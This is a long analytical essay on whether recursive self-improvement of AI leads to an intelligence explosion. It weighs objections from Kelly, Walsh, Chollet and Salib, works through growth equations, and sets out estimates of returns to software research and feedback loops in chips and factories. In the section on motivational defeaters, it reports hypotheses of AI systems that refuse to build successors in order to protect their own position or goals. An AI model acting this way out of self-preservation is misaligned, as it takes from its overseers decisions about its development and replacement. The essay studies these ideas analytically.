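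The comparison with teaching shows that the form of Good's argument isn't enough to make it valid. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI but rejects it for teaching has to point to a difference between the two. The most plausible difference is that AI designers can change the system itself, by enlarging it or altering how it learns, while teachers must work with the brains their pupils already have. This makes an explosion more plausible for AI than for teaching, but it doesn't show that the gains are proportionate.

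### Whether intelligence is one quantity

These calculations treat intelligence as a single number. Kevin Kelly, the critic of Kurzweil's milestone chart, rejects this, and in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most other things. Kelly thinks every mind is a mixture of many abilities and can't be the best at all of them, because improving some means giving up others. He expected AI to bring many new kinds of mind, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".

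Chalmers had already offered a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two abilities, which he calls G and H. G might be skill at programming AI systems, and H some ability that people care about for its own sake, such as skill at science. The argument then needs three premises:

- People can create a system with more of G than they have themselves.
- Multiplying a system's G by some factor multiplies the G of the best system it can create by at least the same factor.
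- A system with enough G will have as much H as anyone likes.

If these hold, both abilities explode unless a defeater prevents it, though they may grow at different rates. If G grows by 10% per generation, it rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, H takes 73 generations to rise a hundredfold.

This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is meaningless, because the argument no longer requires ranking squirrels against octopuses, only comparing each AI designer with the one before it on the same skill. The choice of scale can still create or hide an explosion, as Hutter's chess example showed, so Chalmers limits the argument to measures that roughly match our ordinary judgements of ability.

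Kelly can still object that the link between G and H may be weak. Chalmers accepts that this is an open question and thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. But an AI designer could build systems with abilities it lacks. A brilliant AI engineer who knew no medicine might build an excellent AI doctor, given enough medical data. Even if specialists always beat generalists, as Kelly believes, an AI that specialised in designing AI could build the other specialists.

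Kelly also predicted that a general-purpose mind could do many things only fairly well. That prediction has held up poorly, since the same general-purpose models now write software and prove new theorems. His point that abilities vary independently has held up much better, since some of those models guess when they don't know the answer far more often than a careful expert would.

### The human level as a threshold

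Walsh also asks why an explosion should begin at the human level. He argues that because Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people are close relatives of apes, we should be suspicious of any theory that gives human intelligence a special place. It also isn't clear whether the level that matters is that of an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Some people reply that humans are special because only they can design intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes we are clever enough to start an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

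In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) responded to each of Walsh's objections. He defended the human threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited paper and time can compute whatever any computer can. The thesis gives the threshold little support, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can compute the same things but does not redesign itself.

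A better reply comes from the structure of Chalmers's argument, which requires a new system to be better at design than its creator. If chimpanzees were building AI, the threshold would be the chimpanzee level. The human level matters only because people happen to be the builders, so the argument does not depend on human intelligence being special.

This reply also changes the threshold, because the explosion can start only when AI is better at designing AI than the people who now do it. An AI with the abilities of an average person would be cheap and easy to copy, but it would not be much better at AI research than a person chosen at random. A system could reach the threshold while still below the human level in other ways. Chalmers notes that even a system far less intelligent than people could start the process if it had the right talent for self-improvement.

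Part of Walsh's objection still holds, because surpassing the current designers might not be enough if the next improvement is much harder than the last. Yampolskiy noted in earlier work that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, yet don't understand how it produces their intelligence. Nobody knows how far above the human level a system must be to understand itself. But AI researchers can edit a program and test the result within days, and they have improved neural networks for years without fully understanding them.

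Walsh's argument from the theory of computation is weaker. He points out that no gain in performance will let a machine solve an undecidable problem, one for which no general procedure exists. Yampolskiy replies, correctly, that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve such problems, but only has to be far better than people at solvable ones.

### Doing a task and improving the ability to do it

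Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that believers in a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A program that learns to recognise speech gets better at recognising speech, but its learning algorithm stays the same until a person improves it. People have a similar limitation: they can learn a new skill much more easily than they can become better at learning in general. Average performance on IQ tests rose only slowly over the 20th century.

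Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence, like Good's machine, surpasses people at improving AI by definition. But that leaves open whether anyone will build a machine that fits the definition. Yampolskiy concedes as much when he says that the possibility of improving intelligence is still speculative, which makes this "probably the strongest" of Walsh's objections.

A better reply is that improving learning algorithms is itself a task, so an AI that learns to do AI research gets better at the work Walsh said such systems leave to people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has done some of this work. AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which takes up much of the computing in such networks. They have also helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.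 Walsh's 2016 remark that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves is therefore out of date.

But Walsh's distinction also applies to an AI's successor, which can be better at other tasks without being better at improving AI. If a model's research makes the next one 20% better at law and medicine but no better at AI research, the next model will be no better at finding improvements, and progress won't accelerate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the idea that recursive self-improvement has to increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. The proportionality thesis concerns this capacity, so Walsh's objection amounts to a reason to doubt the thesis.

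François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for neural networks, attacked the same thesis in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment as much as on a brain, so improving the brain alone would be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. He added that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

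Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems does better than random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky gave what seems a decisive reply, that the problems we meet in the world aren't random. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row, it will probably land heads again, and a mind that notices such patterns will do better in almost any environment we might meet.

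He also made a good case that the differences between exceptional people and everyone else reveal little about what a very different mind could do, because all human brains are about the same size and have nearly the same design. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that people would never reach the Moon.

Chollet's strongest objection is that no individual has ever built a human-level AI, and that if civilisation eventually builds one, that AI will be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Good's wording is open to this objection because he compared his machine with "any man", not with the thousands of people whose work goes into a modern AI system. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to match what they did together.

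Yudkowsky's main example in reply was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned over centuries. This refutes the general principle that a single system can't outdo a civilisation's long effort. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. AI research requires expensive experiments with less certain results, so the example may not carry over to it.

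Two other points answer Chollet better. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI, so it is fairer to compare a team of AIs with a team of people. The AIs would also start with the papers, software and computer chips that civilisation has already produced. Good's argument can therefore still work if it compares teams instead of individuals, but it then also needs the premise that AI systems can work together about as well as people do.

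### Whether anyone would build the successor

Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for things that could keep an ability to build better AI from being used, and divides them into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build the next system and active attempts to prevent it. He doesn't count everything that might stop an explosion as a defeater, because the argument would then show only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. For example, a limit on how intelligent a system can be would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

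Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Good described one in 1962: a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks that this would not remove the problem. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the computers that the old one runs on. Giving the new AI the same goal might not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the stronger one will win. Salib argues that an AI faces similar risks when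 it modifies its own code.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to make sure that an improved system keeps the same goals. An AI that can improve itself but can't see the danger will go ahead recklessly, while one with all three abilities will go ahead safely. Only an AI that sees the danger but can't yet remove it has a reason to wait. Salib expects this third case to be common, because people of ordinary intelligence can already understand the danger but haven't solved the problem. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at about the human level if AIs get to decide.

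*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that an AI that can improve itself probably will, because becoming smarter would probably help it get more of whatever it wants. Salib's argument is a good reason not to treat this as certain, but his prediction seems doubtful. An AI could run faster or on more computers with little risk to its goals. It might also think the risk worth taking if its rivals were improving. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to hold back together, but one exception could be enough to start an explosion. Chalmers notes that an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly valued creating greater ones, whereas other AI+ systems might get in the way of a later one with the same goal.

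An AI's reluctance also matters only if the AI can refuse. At present, companies decide whether to train the next model, and governments could stop them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists possible restrictions, including monthly limits on capability gains, mandatory pauses and bans on some methods.

Competition makes such restrictions harder to keep. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent human-level AI, since a foreign power might then build it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same incentive for states that want to overtake their rivals. If AIs designing their successors sped up progress even tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A lasting ban would have to bind every country capable of running the process,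 because any one of them could start it alone.

### What follows if the premises are true

If Chalmers's three premises are all true without the words "before long" and "soon", it follows that there will eventually be superintelligence, unless a defeater intervenes. It will come about through a series of AI systems that each create a better one. This conclusion is weaker than the strong version because it has no time limit.

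The argument is missing a premise about how long each generation takes. At a gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, which is about four years if each lasts a month, 49 years if each lasts a year, and 490 years if each lasts a decade. The proportionality thesis holds in all three cases, but the last is too slow for the strong version.

Chalmers adds a premise to fill this gap. He says AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains, so they should design their successors much faster than we designed them. Walsh objects that speed doesn't bring intelligence, and borrows Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. The example doesn't count against this premise, because Chalmers needs speed only to shorten each generation and relies on the proportionality thesis for the gain in intelligence.

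A more serious worry is that faster thinking may not shorten the time between generations of AI by much. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold. If people take two years to develop a new generation, a fiftyfold speed-up would cut this to about two weeks. That is still very fast, but the strong version depends on a speed-up of roughly this size, and the fiftyfold figure is a guess.

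Even with a premise about speed, the argument doesn't establish the very strong version. If every generation takes a month, there are only finitely many generations by any date, and the latest has finite intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that this is true however large the gain in each generation. Intelligence can become infinite by a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and neither Good's nor Chalmers's reasoning guarantees that.

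### The premises and the AI of 2025 and 2026

Recent AI gives the most support to the first two of Chalmers's premises. In 2010, he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Present models do not yet match a typical person at everything, but in about half that time they have come much closer than he expected. The extension premise has held in one field after another. In Go and parts of mathematics, AI passed the best human experts within a few years of reaching the level of good ones.

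The evidence on the amplification premise is much harder to interpret. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025), a sceptical paper, stated that no AI design had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. AI systems have since taken over more of the research. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) still warns against mistaking AI that helps with research for a reliable process in which AI does most of the work of improving itself. A company could use AI for 90% of its programming while people chose every research direction and judged every result.

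Recent AI has tested the proportionality thesis less than the argument's other premises. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research plan from November, treats as an open question whether gains in the ability to improve AI build on one another across generations. Even a clear gain over a few generations would not prove that the process will keep accelerating.

A useful test would measure how much each model contributes to the next over several generations. If one model cut the time needed to develop its successor by 10%, and the successor cut the time for the following model by 15%, that would be evidence for the thesis. Researchers would also have to account for the staff and computing power that AI companies have been adding. The tenfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce doesn't show whether the thesis is true, because it measures how much AI helps people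 write code, not how much better each model is at improving the next.

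## When self-improvement speeds up, slows down or diverges

Whether progress speeds up once AI does the research depends on how much each gain in ability raises the rate of further gains. An equation for this relationship distinguishes the strong version of the singularity from the very strong one, and shows that the difference between them can be small in practice.

### From the speed explosion to a general equation

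In the speed explosion that Chalmers describes, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, so the times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4

At each doubling, the digital researchers' speed is 4 divided by the number of years left. They are twice as fast with two years left and four times as fast with one year left. A smooth curve through these points obeys an equation that many models of self-improvement use:

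dA/dt = k × A^n

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is its rate of progress, and k is a constant. The exponent n measures the strength of the feedback, since 1% more ability raises the rate of progress by about n%. The speed explosion has n = 2.

The percentage growth rate is k × A^(n−1), so n determines how the rate changes as ability rises. If n is below 1, the rate falls, though ability may still grow without limit. If n is exactly 1, the rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If n is above 1, the rate keeps rising and the curve diverges, meaning that it goes to infinity at a finite date.

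Feedback doesn't have to follow a power of A. For any other rule, dA/dt = f(A), there is a general test. Ability takes dA/f(A) years to rise by a small amount dA, so adding up all the small steps gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, the curve diverges at that time; otherwise, it never diverges. The test assumes that f(A) stays above zero, because growth would stop if it reached zero.

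The rule f(A) = A × ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, fails this test. The integral of 1/f(A) is ln(ln A), which grows extremely slowly (it is only 5.4 when A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) but has no upper limit. The rule produces double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's model.

Toby Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how such a rule might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn from one another. Ord thinks this is a narrow possibility, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily cancel such a small advantage.

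### Kendiukhov's example

Kendiukhov works through a numerical example of the equation. He uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI and assumes that it doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of 46.2% a year. He also assumes that the human brain starts out 100 times as powerful as the best AI, which is about the ratio of a median estimate of the brain's computing power to the speed of a leading supercomputer when he wrote.

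At first the engineers are human. Their intelligence, I, doesn't change, so AI grows exponentially:

dA/dt = k × I × A

It closes the hundredfold gap in ln(100)/0.462 = 9.97 years. AI then replaces the human engineers, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = k × A²

This curve diverges 2.16 years later (1/0.462), about 12 years after the start. The result is not very sensitive to the size of the gap. If the brain were 1,000 times as powerful as AI instead of 100 times, the first phase would last five years longer and the second would take the same time.

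The result is very sensitive to the change from n = 1 to n = 2, and the example gives no evidence for that change. Kendiukhov admits that we cannot predict from today's growth rate what will happen after AI reaches the human level, because any rule can fit that rate with the right choice of k. He suggests watching for growth that starts to accelerate before AI reaches that level. He presents the numbers only as an illustration, which seems right, since processor performance is a poor measure of intelligence.

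The following table shows how strongly growth depends on n. Each AI starts at the human level and initially grows at Kendiukhov's rate of 46.2% a year. The last row uses a rule that behaves like A × ln A at high levels.

| Rule for growth | Time to 100 times human level | Time to a million times human level | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0.9 | 12.7 years | 64.5 years | Never |
| n = 1 | 10.0 years | 29.9 years | Never |
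| n = 1.1 | 8.0 years | 16.2 years | 21.6 years |
| n = 2 | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| A × (1 + ln A) | 3.7 years | 5.8 years | Never |

Raising n from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the very strong version from false to true, but it shortens the time to reach 100 times the human level only from 12.7 years to 8.0. With n = 1.001, the AI reaches that level about eight days sooner than with n = 1, and its intelligence diverges only after more than 2,000 years.

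The curve in the last row never diverges, yet it reaches a million times the human level ten years before the n = 1.1 curve, which does diverge. Growth over the first few years therefore matters more to how soon AI will far surpass people than whether the formula eventually reaches infinity.

### What determines the exponent

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

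rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the same work produces a smaller gain when recalcitrance is high. People do most of the work until the system reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system does most of it.

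Suppose that after the crossover, optimisation power is proportional to the system's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, n = 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever ability doubles, n = 2 and ability diverges. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, the two effects cancel and ability rises by the same amount each year.

The ratio is a useful way to organise the question, but it cannot answer it, because some path of recalcitrance would fit any growth curve. Economists have a model of research with quantities that are easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by a research group that studies trends in AI, applies it to software:

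growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

In this model, A is the efficiency of AI software, the amount of work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves.

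To keep software improving at a constant percentage rate, research effort must grow fast enough for E^λ to keep up with A^β. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Replacing E with A in the model gives

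dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent n is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. In this model, automated research accelerates and diverges if r is above 1, and gradually slows down if r is below 1.

The two numbers are easy to confuse, especially since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent n. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then r is 2 but n is 1.25. Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because efficiency gains produce more and more copies of researchers who are no cleverer than before. He regards the model as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

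Some recent papers make divergence part of the definition of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They call growth that speeds up without more people or computers "self-sustaining acceleration". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as growth whose percentage rate eventually keeps rising at least as fast as some fixed power of A. Any curve that meets this definition diverges, although the definition doesn't mention infinity. Double exponential growth doesn't meet it. Both papers therefore reserve the term for the very strong version on the scale used here.

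### Estimates of the returns to research

The most detailed data come from computer chess. Epoch AI studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves play. It converted these improvements into equivalent gains in computing power and used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still plausible.

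They also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. Their median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields. But each field had only one usable figure for progress, an average growth rate, and the uncertainty was large enough to include values of r below 1, so they put more weight on chess. An estimate of r for the whole US economy is about 0.32, so software research seems to give unusually high returns.

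More recent estimates of r are somewhat higher. Ho and Whitfill (2025) examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The range of uncertainty still includes 1, and Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect.

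A simple calculation shows how much those measures matter. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling annually. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast AI software has been improving, which would imply very different values of r:

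| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | Initial training, from an older study | 1.2 |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | All software improvements, from a 2026 study | 2.5 |

The denominator, growth in research effort, is uncertain too. If effort has instead grown 3.3-fold a year, as the total number of AI chips has, a threefold gain in efficiency implies an r of 0.9. Better data from AI companies would help a great deal, since no published figures show how much computing power they use to run AI researchers.

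Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the research model with λ = 1, reaching that speed requires efficiency to rise about 130-fold if r is 1.9, but a millionfold if r is 1.2. If returns fell as the easiest improvements ran out, an explosion that started with r at 1.2 might therefore slow down long before progress became ten times as fast.

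The calculation of r assumes that AI does all the research, so a value above 1 also doesn't mean that progress is already accelerating by itself. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People still did much of the rest or supervised it closely.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

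This estimate seems the most relevant to what is happening in 2026, though it is a rough calculation from people's reports of their own productivity. It suggests that AI is speeding up research but that progress would not yet keep accelerating without more staff and computers. It is compatible with an r above 1, because the feedback should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), even full automation might not cause an intelligence explosion unless AI labour can substitute for the computing power that experiments use.

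### Yudkowsky's reactor and the length of a generation

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked a similar question before these estimates existed. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gets by using the ability it has to improve itself. He again compared self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He then described three possible outcomes:

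- **Fizzle** (a factor below 1): progress dies out, perhaps because AI needs exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance.
- **Combustion** (a factor slightly above 1): AI gradually speeds up the world economy, as Hanson expects, and no single system pulls far ahead.
- **Explosion** (a factor well above 1): an AI rapidly improves its own software and obtains more hardware, without having to wait for new chip factories.

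Yudkowsky based part of his argument for the explosion on human evolution. Our ancestors did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concluded that large gains in intelligence had not required exponentially more evolutionary work, though he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence against the fizzle. But evolution did not use intelligence to design brains, so the argument doesn't show how quickly an AI could turn greater intelligence into further improvements.

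The reactor comparison is more useful for showing why time matters. The multiplication factor determines whether a reaction grows, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. In the first self-sustaining human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the factor was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the about 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If it hadn't needed them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same factor.

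Generation time is also the main subject of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equations so far assume that ability feeds back into research continuously, but an AI company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Suppose ability starts at 1, and each year's new model has the previous model's ability plus the square of that ability. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. Ability always stays finite with these yearly steps, but the continuous version of the same rule, with n = 2, reaches infinity after one year.

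Ord proves that growth in steps diverges only if ability increases without an upper limit over an endless series of generations and all those generations fit into a finite time. The second condition is much harder to meet, and no amount of extra growth can make up for failing it.

For example, suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so ability cannot diverge in a finite time, even if every generation multiplies it by an enormous and increasing factor. If the times shrink only slightly faster, with the nth generation taking 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years. Ability can then diverge even if the gains keep shrinking, as long as they add up to infinity.

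Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate without diverging, and generation times seem very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes unless someone also improved the model. Better training methods take months to put into practice, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through four phases. First, AI improves exponentially while people do the research. Automation then shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, ability approaches an upper limit and levels off. This path would satisfy the strong version if the fast phases carried AI far enough beyond people. Only the second phase would look like the very strong version,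 and only for part of that phase.

Observers during the second phase would find it hard to tell where growth was heading. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued forever, the growth rate would rise without limit, but ability would still be finite on every date. Divergence depends on the whole future of the curve, so measurements over a few months or years can't establish it. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

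### Software, chips and factories

Some parts of AI development take much longer than others to produce a new generation. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip factories. For each loop, they estimated the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation and how far the loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

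| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

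Self-improvement is more likely to speed up in the slower feedback loops. Software is the most doubtful case because r is uncertain. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though these inputs include more than researchers' work. Chip production is the easiest case to argue for. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, and any improvement in their design then makes growth accelerate. Davidson and colleagues describe these estimates, which leave out regulation and conflict, as very rough.

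Loops that are too weak to accelerate separately can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither loop reaches the 1% it needs for acceleration. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop that is already operating, in which better AI earns a company more revenue, which it spends on more chips and data.

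The size of a software explosion depends on r and the room for improvement. A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings. The next table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes six months, that computing power stays fixed, and that λ = 1. It includes the chess estimate of r and both ends of Ho and Whitfill's central range.

| r | Time for each doubling | Thousandfold gain | Trillionfold gain |
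|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer than the last | 10 years | 956 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter than the last | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

A thousandfold gain takes about seven years longer with an r of 0.83 than with an r of 1.2. For a trillionfold gain, the time rises from a few years at 1.2 to almost a millennium at 0.83. The value of r therefore matters most if there is a lot of room for improvement. With an r of 1.9, most of the doublings would take less than a day, but real training takes longer than that.

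These are gains in efficiency, and nobody knows how much more intelligent they would make an AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate from recent history that a thousandfold increase in effective compute brings an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. If that relationship continues, a trillionfold gain from software would amount to four such improvements. Better chip technology would add about two more, and greater chip production on Earth slightly less than two. Together, these gains would probably take AI that starts at the human level well beyond it, but its intelligence would still be finite.

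Davidson and colleagues find several paths fairly plausible. Software might improve rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slow down until better chips arrive, so AI progress would come in bursts. Or software might never accelerate by itself, and an explosion might build gradually as robots expand the chip industry. A larger software explosion might shorten the delays in making chips, so the slower loops would be fast from the start. They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes about three months. Even with very aggressive assumptions, a model of takeoff gave a transition that lasted months.

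### What infinity in a model means

The infinity in these models is a sign that some factor they leave out must take over before ability becomes infinite. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard mathematical singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". For AI, the missing factor could be a minimum time between generations or a limit on computing power.

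The n = 2 curve from Kendiukhov's example shows what such a change might look like. Each doubling takes less time as the AI improves, and at 13 times the human level, a doubling takes one month. Suppose no AI can double its ability faster than that. Growth then leaves the curve after two years and becomes exponential, with one doubling a month. The AI's ability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still reaches 1,000 times the human level after about 2.5 years, instead of the 2.2 years the formula predicts.

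Removing the infinity from a model is therefore a poor argument against the strong version. The missing factor would count against the strong version only if it took effect before AI was far beyond the human level. The date of the infinity doesn't settle this, because the factor could take effect well before that date or just before it.

An infinity can also come from the choice of measure, as in Hutter's chess example. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to an early problem in black hole physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came only from his choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

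If a measure grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures of AI could become infinite while other abilities remained ordinary. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. An AI that never failed at such tasks, however long, would have an infinite score. It might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, and another AI might do the same tasks with much less computing power.

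## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

Most critics of the strong version accept that AI could pass the human level but doubt that later improvements would stay large and fast for long enough to leave people far behind.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted that the singularity was near, partly because of what they called the "complexity brake". This is the tendency for scientists to need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress as they learn more about a natural system. They thought this was especially true of the mind. They argued that nobody could write software as capable as a person without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which would come slowly however fast computers became.

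Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain looks, because the genome that specifies it would compress to about 50 million bytes. Engineers have since advanced AI by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without the theory of thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary and without copying the brain as Kurzweil expected. The complexity brake could still slow progress on these models if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

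There is good evidence of diminishing returns to research in other fields. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the rest take longer and longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields were growing 15% more slowly. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more money and people into chip research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold.

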